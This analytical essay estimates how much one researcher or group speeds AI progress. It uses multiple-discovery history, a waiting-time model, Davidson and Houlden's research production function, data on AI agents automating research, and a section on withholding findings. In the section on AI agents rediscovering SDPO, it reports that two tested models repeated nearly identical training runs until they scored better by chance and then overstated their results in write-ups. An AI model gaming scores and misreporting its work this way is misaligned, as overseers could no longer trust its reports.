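Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, when the closest earlier work was about 20 years old. Yet several engineers, among them William Tuller in the United States and Jacques Laplume in France, published formulas for the capacity of a noisy channel in the same year. They lacked Shannon's proof that, at any rate below that capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes, and apparently no one else found that proof independently. Most large discoveries, if divided finely enough, would include some parts that several people were about to find and others that nobody else was.

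It is easier to see how long an idea takes to be found again when its first audience ignored it, because the rediscovery has a date. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists rediscovered them 34 years later, in 1900. Because biologists ignored Mendel's work at first, it advanced biology very little in the meantime. Merton stresses that a discovery has to be noticed before it affects a science, and that finding it several times makes this more likely.

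Researchers may find an idea and still not use it. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries derived the same formula for the conditions of a nuclear chain reaction. Enmity or secrecy kept them from sharing their work, so this is unusually strong evidence of independent discovery. *Convergence* recounts that four of the six considered the formula merely theoretical, and only two built it into their experiments.

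### Cases from deep learning

Deep learning researchers have several times published nearly the same idea within weeks or months of each other. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress examples into a few random variables and to generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published the method in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind published essentially the same one a few weeks later. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft several words, which the larger one then checks all at once. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google described it two months before a DeepMind team that had worked independently. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, so these two teams were less separate than competitors would be.

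Other ideas took much longer to develop even though the first version was public. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data, for tasks from translation to speech recognition. OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 built on this and added model size and compute. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, in 2014, in a translation network that still read text one word at a time. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, date from a 2015 paper by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, but few people used them until a Berkeley team made them work well in 2020.

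| Idea | Earlier publication | Later publication | Interval | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders | Amsterdam, 20 December 2013 | DeepMind, 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Independent |
| Speculative decoding | Google, 30 November 2022 | DeepMind, 2 February 2023 | 64 days | Independent |
| Scaling laws | Baidu, 1 December 2017 | OpenAI, 23 January 2020 | 26 months | Later work cites earlier |
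| Attention, then the Transformer | Montreal and Bremen, 1 September 2014 | Google, 12 June 2017 | 33 months | Later work builds on earlier |
| Diffusion models | Stanford and Berkeley, 12 March 2015 | Berkeley, 19 June 2020 | 63 months | Later work builds on earlier |

The short intervals are probably not typical. A team that reaches the same result nine months after its rivals has little left to publish, so independent discoveries produce two papers only when they are nearly simultaneous. On the other hand, a count of new terms like the one in evolutionary biology would have missed the first case in the table, because the Amsterdam team called the method "auto-encoding variational Bayes" and the DeepMind team called it "stochastic backpropagation".

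The long intervals show that years can pass before anyone takes the next step from a published idea. They don't measure how long a rival would have needed, since the later teams had read the earlier papers. Anyone in the field could have dropped the part of the translation network that processed words one at a time after September 2014. In 2016 a Google team did so for the smaller task of comparing pairs of sentences, and one of its members, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-authored the Transformer paper.

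Five weeks before Google's Transformer paper appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation network that also processed all the words at once, but combined attention with a different operation, convolution. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored 25.2, against 28.4 for the larger version of the Transformer. At least two companies were trying to solve the same problem, and without Google's paper the field might have adopted Facebook's design. It is hard to say whether that design would have scaled as well, or how soon somebody would have removed the convolutions.

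Some ideas went nearly unused for decades. Researchers at Bell Labs fitted power laws to learning curves in 1993. Robert Jacobs and colleagues described mixtures of experts in 1991, and Google applied them to very large language models in 2017. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed networks in which one part rapidly rewrites the weights of another, and in 2021 he and two colleagues showed that these networks are mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the Transformer's attention. The timeline would probably have changed very little if any of these inventors had done something else, because later researchers mostly returned to the ideas once they had enough compute to benefit from them.

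### A model of the wait

A simple model connects the number of rivals to counterfactual delay. Suppose n groups are looking for an idea, and each finds it at a constant rate of h per year, independently of the others. The chance that a given group hasn't found it after t years is e^(−ht). The chance that none of them has is e^(−nht), so the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(nh) years.

If h = 0.2, a group working alone would need five years on average to find the idea, and the first of ten groups would find it in half a year on average. If one of the ten stops looking, the average wait for the other nine is 1/(9 × 0.2), or 0.556 years, so its absence delays the discovery by about 20 days. If that group has instead already found the idea and hides it, the others will still need another 0.556 years on average, or about 6.7 months.

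| Groups | Expected wait | Added delay if one group doesn't look | Added delay if the first finder hides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 20 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 20 days | 6.7 months |
| 30 | 2 months | 2 days | 2.1 months |

The last two columns always differ by a factor of n. A group among ten equals comes first only one time in ten, and the other nine times its search doesn't change the date of the discovery. The expected delay is therefore very different for a researcher deciding whether to start a project than for one deciding whether to publish a finished result, even when the idea is the same. These delays apply to a single idea, which may account for only a small part of the field's progress.

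The 20-day figure assumes that the groups have equal rates. If one group supplies half of the combined rate, removing it doubles the expected wait from six months to a year. Merton described a genius as the equivalent of many lesser scientists, which amounts to saying that h varies a great deal between people.

It also depends on the groups being independent, and Merton gives a reason why they usually aren't. Scientists who have never met respond to the same influences, so they take up the same problems at the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. In deep learning, researchers use the same chips, software and published models. When a new tool or a larger budget brings an idea within reach, it does so for many groups at once, and several may find it within weeks. Before that, an extra group may not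 bring the idea any sooner. In such cases, one group's absence delays the idea even less than the model suggests.

Shared habits can instead make the wait longer. If ten groups follow only three approaches between them, and only one group follows the approach that works, the effective n is closer to three than ten, and may even be close to one. With an effective n of three, that group's absence delays the idea by ten months instead of 20 days. In an example from Gwern's *Timing Technology*, Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality headset company Oculus, said that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. According to the essay, successes also make people forget the failed attempts before them. A history of such cases may therefore undercount the groups that were looking and make the winner seem more alone than it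 was.

Nobody knows h in advance, and this uncertainty increases the expected delay from one group's absence. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be easy (h = 0.38) or hard (h = 0.02), so that the average h is still 0.2. With ten groups, one group's absence delays the discovery by 11 days if the idea is easy and 203 days if it is hard. The average delay is 107 days, more than five times the delay when h is known to be 0.2, and nearly all of it comes from the hard case.

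Finding an idea quickly is evidence that it was easy. A group has a 32 per cent chance of finding an easy idea within a year of work, but only a 2 per cent chance of finding a hard one. A group that succeeds within a year should therefore consider the idea 94 per cent likely to be easy, and expect others to find it soon. If a result came quickly after a new model or tool appeared, other groups were probably close to it too.

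### More compute makes some ideas easier to notice

In the model h is constant, but Forethought argues that for scale-dependent ideas it should rise as experiments get larger. A new method has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning. If the new method's advantage grows with compute, then with enough compute it can win despite bad settings and careless engineering, and researchers need less skill to see that it is promising.

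Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Someone who then built a very poor version of it would still notice the improvement, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times. At smaller scales, Forethought puts the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 6-fold with 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold with 10^17. If poor engineering wasted nine-tenths of the gain, the Transformer would look worse than the LSTM at the first scale (0.6-fold) and almost three times as good at the second, so the same mediocre experiment would lead a researcher to drop the idea at 10^15 FLOP and pursue it at 10^17.

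A rising h shortens the wait considerably. Suppose the field's combined rate of finding an idea is 0.2 a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone has found the idea reaches one half after about 3.5 years. If the rate doubles every year, this takes about 1.8 years. Someone who prevents or hides such a discovery would therefore gain less time than if the rate were constant. The idea would also give a larger gain when it did arrive. In Forethought's example, an idea that gives a 3-fold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if it were discovered much later, so the field would recover some of the lost ground in a single step.

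The history of mixtures of experts and diffusion models fits this argument, though both were already published and researchers only had to take them up again. The argument is harder to apply to an idea that nobody has had. A large advantage is easy to notice only after somebody has built the design that has it, and Forethought's imaginary experimenter already has a design to try. Many first versions also don't train at all, and a larger budget then makes the failure more expensive without making the idea any clearer.

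Without Transformers, compute might also have grown more slowly. Companies paid for much larger training runs partly because Transformers kept improving as they grew. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that LSTMs improved more slowly with scale, so investors might have lost interest before training runs were large enough for a bad Transformer to stand out. Forethought's argument is strongest when compute is growing for other reasons, as it is now, with several companies committed to larger models.

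### Can AI agents rediscover a recent idea?

To estimate whether someone else would have found an idea without its discoverer, researchers can give the problem to AI models whose training data ends before the solution appeared. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by Epoch AI, using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing baseline, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a better training method.

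Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and overstated the results in their write-ups.

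Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method it developed from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Claude Fable 5 also failed to match the original score when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

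The imaginary bad Transformer would still look like a success because its advantage is 100-fold. The failure of Fable 5.1 is a counterexample, because SDPO's advantage was evidently small enough for a poor implementation to lose it. Even someone who has the right idea may then abandon it. Most ideas in machine learning are probably more like SDPO, so each may be less inevitable than the few largest ideas, though each also matters less.

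The test is weak evidence of how soon human rivals would find the same idea. It involved only two models and one idea, and if each model had a 50 per cent chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. No human team attempted the same task with the same budget, so there is no human result to compare with the 15 per cent. Many competent researchers would probably also fail to match a particular successful paper with 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI picked its target after it had succeeded, whereas the field can make many attempts and needs only one to work. A rival also doesn't have to find SDPO if another method gives the same gain.

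Other evidence on AI researchers is mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that in many tests agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but its own two case studies suggest that they can't yet do more open-ended research. Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where they looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception, which public benchmarks already measure. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. Eight hours is very little time for research, so this is far from showing that agents could replace a research team. But where a quick, reliable score is available, a company can run many such agents at once. In the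 waiting-time model, that raises n for ideas of this kind, so one person's decision not to look for them matters less.

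## How much one researcher adds to the speed of progress

The waiting-time model applies to one idea at a time and uses the number of groups looking for it. But most researchers work on many small improvements over the years, and nobody can list in advance the ideas a particular person will have. Forecasters therefore start from the total amount of research and ask how much one person changes it. They use a production function, a formula from economics that relates inputs to outputs. Here the inputs are people and experiments, and the output is better software.

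### The research production function

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a standard version from the economics of growth. Without the constants that only fix the units, it is

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

- S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. "Software" covers algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a trained model, which is to say everything except additional compute.
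- R is research effort. It combines L, the labour of researchers, with C, the compute they use for experiments.
- α is the weight of labour against compute. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers without giving them more compute raises R by 41 per cent.
- λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another, which economists call "stepping on toes".
- β measures how quickly people use up the easy ideas. If β is 1/3, then once software is eight times as good, the same effort produces half the percentage improvement.
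- a is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software, a · R^λ / S^β. One per cent more labour therefore raises this rate by about λα per cent, and λα is called the labour elasticity.

The formula describes averages. It doesn't include breakthroughs, and it treats researchers as interchangeable, so allowing for exceptional researchers means counting each one as several units of labour.

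### A worked example

Suppose that 5,000 equally productive researchers do all the work that matters for the most capable models, and that the labour elasticity is 0.4. Suppose also that software supplies half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that growing compute supplies the other half regardless of who works in the field. At the present pace, AI would reach a given level in five years. Now suppose that one researcher leaves the field permanently.

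Without one average researcher, the field has 0.02 per cent less labour. Software progress slows by 0.4 times that, or 0.008 per cent, and overall progress slows by half as much, or 0.004 per cent. Five years' progress then takes 0.0002 years longer, or about an hour and three-quarters. If the missing researcher did the work of 100 average ones, the delay would be about a week.

The number of researchers is the easiest assumption to dispute. An average departure delays progress by nearly nine hours if only 1,000 people's work matters, but by 21 minutes if 25,000 people's does. The figure is an average over very different careers. Someone who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an idea that brings advanced AI forward by 73 days, and who otherwise makes no difference, also has an expected effect of an hour and three-quarters.

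When a researcher leaves frontier AI, their company will probably hire a replacement. If the new person is 80 per cent as productive and would otherwise have worked outside frontier AI, the field loses only a fifth of the first researcher's output. If the company hires from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy to fill, and so on until some company hires a newcomer to the field. The field then loses the difference in output between the researcher who left and that newcomer, even if the first company found an equally good replacement.

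The remaining researchers also make up some of the lost ground. After the departure, software is slightly less advanced than it would have been, so slightly more of the easy ideas are left. The size of this effect depends on β. Davidson and Houlden define the returns to software research as r = λα/β and give a median estimate of 1.2, so an elasticity of 0.4 implies that β is 1/3. They put the growth of effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra compute, at about tenfold a year. If half of that is software, software improves √10-fold, or about 3.2-fold, a year, a continuous growth rate g of 1.15. Over T years, the delay shrinks by the factor

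(1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = βgT

provided that the field expands its research effort fast enough to keep software growing steadily. For five years x is 1.9 and the factor is 0.44.

| Who leaves | Delay, simple estimate | Delay, allowing for used-up ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher, no replacement | 1 hour 45 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Average researcher, newcomer 80% as productive | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
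| Someone worth 100, no replacement | 7 days | 3 days |
| Someone worth 100, newcomer worth 60 | 3 days | 1.3 days |

On these assumptions, losing one average researcher would delay the goal by at most about 55 minutes, however distant it is. But Davidson and Houlden estimated r for a future in which AI does the research, and their range is 0.4 to 3.6. Across that range, the 47-minute delay in the first row could be anywhere from 18 to 78 minutes.

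Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, has made a similar estimate about himself. In what he called a wild guess, his work there put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. With the elasticity and software share from the worked example, a 0.3 per cent speed-up requires 1.5 per cent of the field's effective labour. In a field of 1,000 people, he would have contributed as much as about 15 average researchers. Some critics think RLHF had a far larger effect than he estimated.

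His ranking gives another rough check. If 100 people each added 0.3 per cent, together they would account for about 30 per cent of the speed of progress. That is a lot for 100 people, but it isn't absurd, because the field was much smaller then.

Guesses about how many departures would halve the speed of progress imply more inequality between researchers. One commenter on a forum, who claimed no special knowledge, guessed that between 25 and 1,000 of the top people would have to leave, and later raised the lower figure to 100. In the worked example, halving overall progress would require software progress to stop, because compute supplies the other half. Even halving software progress alone would require the field to lose 82 per cent of its labour, since 0.18^0.4 is about 0.5. If 1,000 people out of 5,000 supply 82 per cent of the labour, each of them does the work of about 19 of the others.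 If 100 people do, each is worth about 230 of the others, and if 25 do, more than 900. If those ratios are implausible, either more people would have to leave or leaders matter in ways that adding up labour doesn't capture.

### How unequal researchers are

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates two skills that the basic formula combines, coding and research taste. Coding skill lets a company run experiments faster. Research taste is the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from their results, so better taste means more progress from each experiment.

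The AI Futures Project assumes that the best human researchers have about 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and it extends the same scale to AI systems that exceed any human. Its evidence on differences between people includes a survey of only twelve people. In the worked example, a factor of 3.7 would turn an hour and three-quarters into six and a half hours, which is much less than a week.

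The model averages the taste of everyone in a company, which probably understates the effect of people who decide what others work on. In a company with 1,000 researchers, replacing one person with a taste of 3.7 by a median researcher lowers the average by 0.27 per cent. If that person also leads a team of 50 and makes each member's experiments 20 per cent more valuable, the company loses the equivalent of another ten researchers. So if someone contributes as much as dozens of average researchers, it is more likely because of the decisions they make for others than because of their own experiments. Losing such a person matters less if a deputy would have made most of the same decisions.

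Pay suggests much larger differences. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and several hundred times as much as a postdoctoral researcher on about $50,000. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained that small differences in ability can produce such gaps when one person's work can reach a very large market and customers can't make up for lower quality by buying more. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but he is far better known than the runner-up.

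In AI, one improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion users, and a company with limited compute can't easily replace good judgement with more people. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they end up with the same two insights. In this example, the superstar is only 1.5 times as productive as a very good researcher, but no number of very good researchers can fully replace the superstar.

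Competition between companies makes pay an even worse measure of a researcher's effect on the field. Suppose two equal companies are competing for a $100 billion market that only one can win. A researcher who raises one company's chance from 50 to 50.1 per cent is worth $100 million to it and costs its rival the same amount, but may hardly change when the technology arrives. Researchers also know the results of expensive experiments, so a company may pay for what a new employee already knows rather than for what that person will discover. Hiring that person can speed up the field, because the new employer no longer has to repeat the experiments, but this speedup has little to do with the employee's ability.

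In 2026 many prominent researchers changed employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic in the same month. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Researchers make such moves for compute and a say in what their company builds, as well as for money. Those who change companies still work in the field, so we can't infer much from Google's loss about what would happen if Shazeer or Jumper stopped working on AI. The moves still do some harm to the field as a whole, because they interrupt projects and break up teams.

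Deaths are a better test of one researcher's effect than departures, since a scientist who dies doesn't join a competitor. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied eminent life scientists who died while they were still active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. But when Azoulay and his colleagues later studied whole subfields, they found that collaborators published less in the dead scientist's area and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently the outsiders had been unwilling or unable to challenge the eminent scientist.

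These results suggest that a star's contribution to a field is smaller than the star's own output, because some of that output displaces other people's work. They don't fully apply to AI. A biologist with a new idea can apply for a grant and start a laboratory, but an outsider who wants to take frontier AI in a new direction usually needs a company's compute. On the other hand, a senior researcher who controls much of that compute may hold back other approaches, much as the eminent biologists did. If so, the field might lose much less from that researcher's departure than their record suggests, and could even gain.

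### Labour against compute

Everything so far depends on an elasticity of 0.4. The main argument for a low elasticity is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee, while compute kept growing as before. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

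Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that more people would help little because a backlog of experiments was waiting for compute. There is more room to speed up small experiments, because writing the code for them usually takes longer than running them. But small experiments can miss methods that only work on larger models. One researcher gave the example of RLHF, which may do nothing for a model like GPT-2 and still work on GPT-3.

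The guesses range from 2 to 20 times the old pace. If compute keeps supplying half of that old pace, software would have to improve 3 to 39 times as fast to reach those totals. Over a 900-fold increase in labour, that corresponds to an elasticity between 0.16 and 0.54. The figure of 0.4 lies within that range, but five people's guesses about an imaginary company don't establish it. The elasticity for headcount alone may be lower, because thinking thirty times as fast is probably worth more than having thirty times as many people, who would have to coordinate their work.

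A more recent but indirect indication comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), for which the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. There were 101 respondents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the two losses are equally bad, 0.6^α = 0.7^(1−α), which gives labour a weight α of 0.41 and compute 0.59. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, the labour elasticity would be a little lower than 0.41.

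This calculation relies heavily on two hypothetical questions. The answers also describe teams that already have agents, which can do part of a missing colleague's work, so people may mind losing colleagues less than they would have a few years ago. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa (2026) uses in a note on research at Anthropic, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. But the labour figure is for researchers working faster, not for having more of them.

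The production function makes a further assumption, which Davidson and Houlden call important, about how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the general formula,

R = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is 1, this reduces to the earlier version. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of compute with more labour. The table uses α = 0.4.

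| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Fall in effort if one of 5,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.008% |
| 1 | 15 times | 0.008% |
| 2 | 159 times | 0.008% |

The disputed value of σ determines whether automated research would lead to explosive progress, because automation would greatly change the mix of labour and compute. It makes no difference to one person's decision to leave, as long as the estimate of α is right, because the effect of a small change in labour depends only on α.

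Attempts to measure σ have given contradictory answers. One analysis uses estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute is measured in FLOP, the estimate of σ is about 2.6. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies put a larger share of their spending into it, as one would expect if compute could do some of the researchers' work. If compute is instead measured in experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate is about zero, which means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, but the companies kept paying for them.

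The second version better reflects how companies test methods that work only at scale, and the people who made the estimates prefer it. But they lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always the same multiple of training compute. This nearly amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the result hard to trust. The interviewees' guesses also fit badly with a very low σ. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would raise research effort by at most two-thirds.

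A separate analysis from 2026 adapts the AI Futures Project's model to a company whose compute is suddenly cut to a tenth for experiments, for AI agents that do research and for training its main models. In the model, progress slows about sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is tenfold at first, then eases as better software makes each remaining FLOP more productive. If the returns to software research are very low, the slowdown stays near tenfold, and if they are very high, it is only as large as the fall in research effort.

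By comparison, if nine-tenths of the researchers in the worked example left, software progress would fall to 40 per cent of its old speed and overall progress to 70 per cent, so reaching the same level would take 1.4 times as long. The two cases aren't quite parallel, because the cut in compute also shrinks the training runs, while in the example compute keeps growing after most of the staff have gone. The formula also wasn't built for losses that large. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who control compute can affect timelines far more than almost any individual researcher.

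Scarce compute also makes researchers easier to replace. When someone leaves a company with a backlog of experiments, the compute they would have used goes to the next experiments in the queue. The company loses only the difference in value between those experiments and the ones the researcher would have run. This difference is small for a researcher with ordinary judgement and larger for one with unusually good taste, which is another reason why averages are a poor guide to how much the top researchers add.

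### What automation does to one person's weight

AI agents do a growing part of the work that the production function counts as labour. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

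How much a researcher who uses AI agents adds to the speed of progress depends on whether colleagues can take over the agents when the researcher leaves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher at OpenAI now has agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Suppose one such agent-day is worth a fifth of a human day. Each researcher and their agents then supply 2.14 days of labour every day, one of which is the researcher's own. If colleagues can take over the agents, a departure delays the field less than half as much as before, about 49 minutes in the worked example. If colleagues are already supervising as many agents as they can, the agents' work is lost too, and the delay is still an hour and three-quarters.

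Agents may also make researchers more unequal. In October, researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day, nearly ten times as much as the median researcher, who used $2,400. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures that put the ratio at about seven a month earlier. Spending doesn't measure output, and some of the heaviest users may be wasteful. But if researchers with good taste no longer need a large team to try out ideas, their taste affects more experiments than it used to.

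So far, people supply most of the research taste. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. When OpenAI asked who had thought of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

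While this continues, automation probably shifts influence from people who run experiments to people who choose which to run. In the same report, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. An engineer who leaves OpenAI therefore affects its research less than one who left a few years ago, and someone who sets research directions may now have more effect.

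Estimates of the total speed-up also bear on how much labour matters. Kwa, a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and AI didn't help with the rest, each researcher's output rose by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Kwa shows that this result barely depends on whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. It depends more on whether the new code is as useful as the old, and he prefers a figure of about 2.5 to allow for longer or less valuable code. With Greenblatt's weights, a 2.83-fold rise in researchers' output speeds up AI research as a whole by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, because compute also limits progress.

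METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings at length. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the current speed-up. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

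Kwa's estimate and METR's are close, but the staff's own impressions are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. With Greenblatt's weights, that would make research almost four times as fast. Either labour counts for less than he thinks, or people overrate what AI does for them, as they did in an experiment METR ran in early 2025. Programmers in it believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The trades that OpenAI's staff would accept imply a much smaller gain. With α at 0.41, losing 40 per cent of headcount leaves 81 per cent of research effort, so a team that would just accept this loss to keep its agents values them at a gain of only about 23 per cent. In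 response to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Faster progress shortens the delay that one researcher's departure causes. If all progress doubles in speed and each person's share of the labour stays the same, the five years in the worked example become two and a half, and the delay falls from 105 minutes to 53.

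If AI eventually does all the research, the amount of research labour will no longer depend on the number of people. Davidson and Houlden model this stage by making labour (L) proportional to the level of software (S), so better software supplies more labour to improve software further. With compute held fixed, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. If β is 1/3 and λα is 0.4, this factor is 0.955, so each doubling takes 4.5 per cent less time than the last. Raising β to 0.5 would make each doubling take 7 per cent longer instead. They think acceleration is somewhat more likely than not, and give about a 60 per cent chance that this process would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year.

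In this model, a human researcher who left during the automated stage would have no effect on progress, but one who left earlier would still delay it. The speed of progress depends only on the level of software, so a field that enters the automated stage 47 minutes late reaches every later milestone 47 minutes late, even if progress becomes ten times as fast.

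## What happens when capability research is withheld

In the production function, software is a common stock that every researcher builds on, which is realistic only if researchers share their results. In the waiting-time model, a group that hides a finished result delays its rivals much more than a group that never looked for one. In practice, the length of the delay depends on what the group hides.

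If nobody outside a laboratory knows that something works, rivals may not look for it, and they learn of it only when one of them comes across it or hears about it. If they know that it works but not how, they have to reconstruct the method, but they don't risk spending years on a dead end. If the laboratory publishes the method but withholds the code and the trained weights, rivals have to repeat the engineering and pay for their own training run. If it withholds the product, customers wait, and rivals can't study or copy what the product does.

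Suppose a rival needs two years to suspect that an idea works, six months to reconstruct it and three months to train a model. Concealing everything then delays the rival by up to 33 months. Announcing the result but concealing the method removes the first two years, so the delay is only nine months.

### Keeping a fact secret

In November 2026, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its new papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When* that rumours of a devastating breakthrough soon reached the press. According to the timeline in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, an entrepreneur who said he knew about the main paper posted a hash of its title, a code computed from the text. Somebody worked out the title by the next morning, and Anthropic released the papers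 that evening. They contained no practical attack on encryption in use.

A second set of findings is more serious. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are urging everyone to move to newer standards, but they are not publishing their methods or the dates of the discoveries. The companies had good reason to disclose that the weaknesses exist, because people can't replace weak encryption without knowing it is weak. But anyone hoping to attack the old encryption now knows there is something to find. Google and Mozilla gave a further hint two days earlier, when they announced a move away from one particular widely used standard. Since two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third with comparable models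 could probably do the same.

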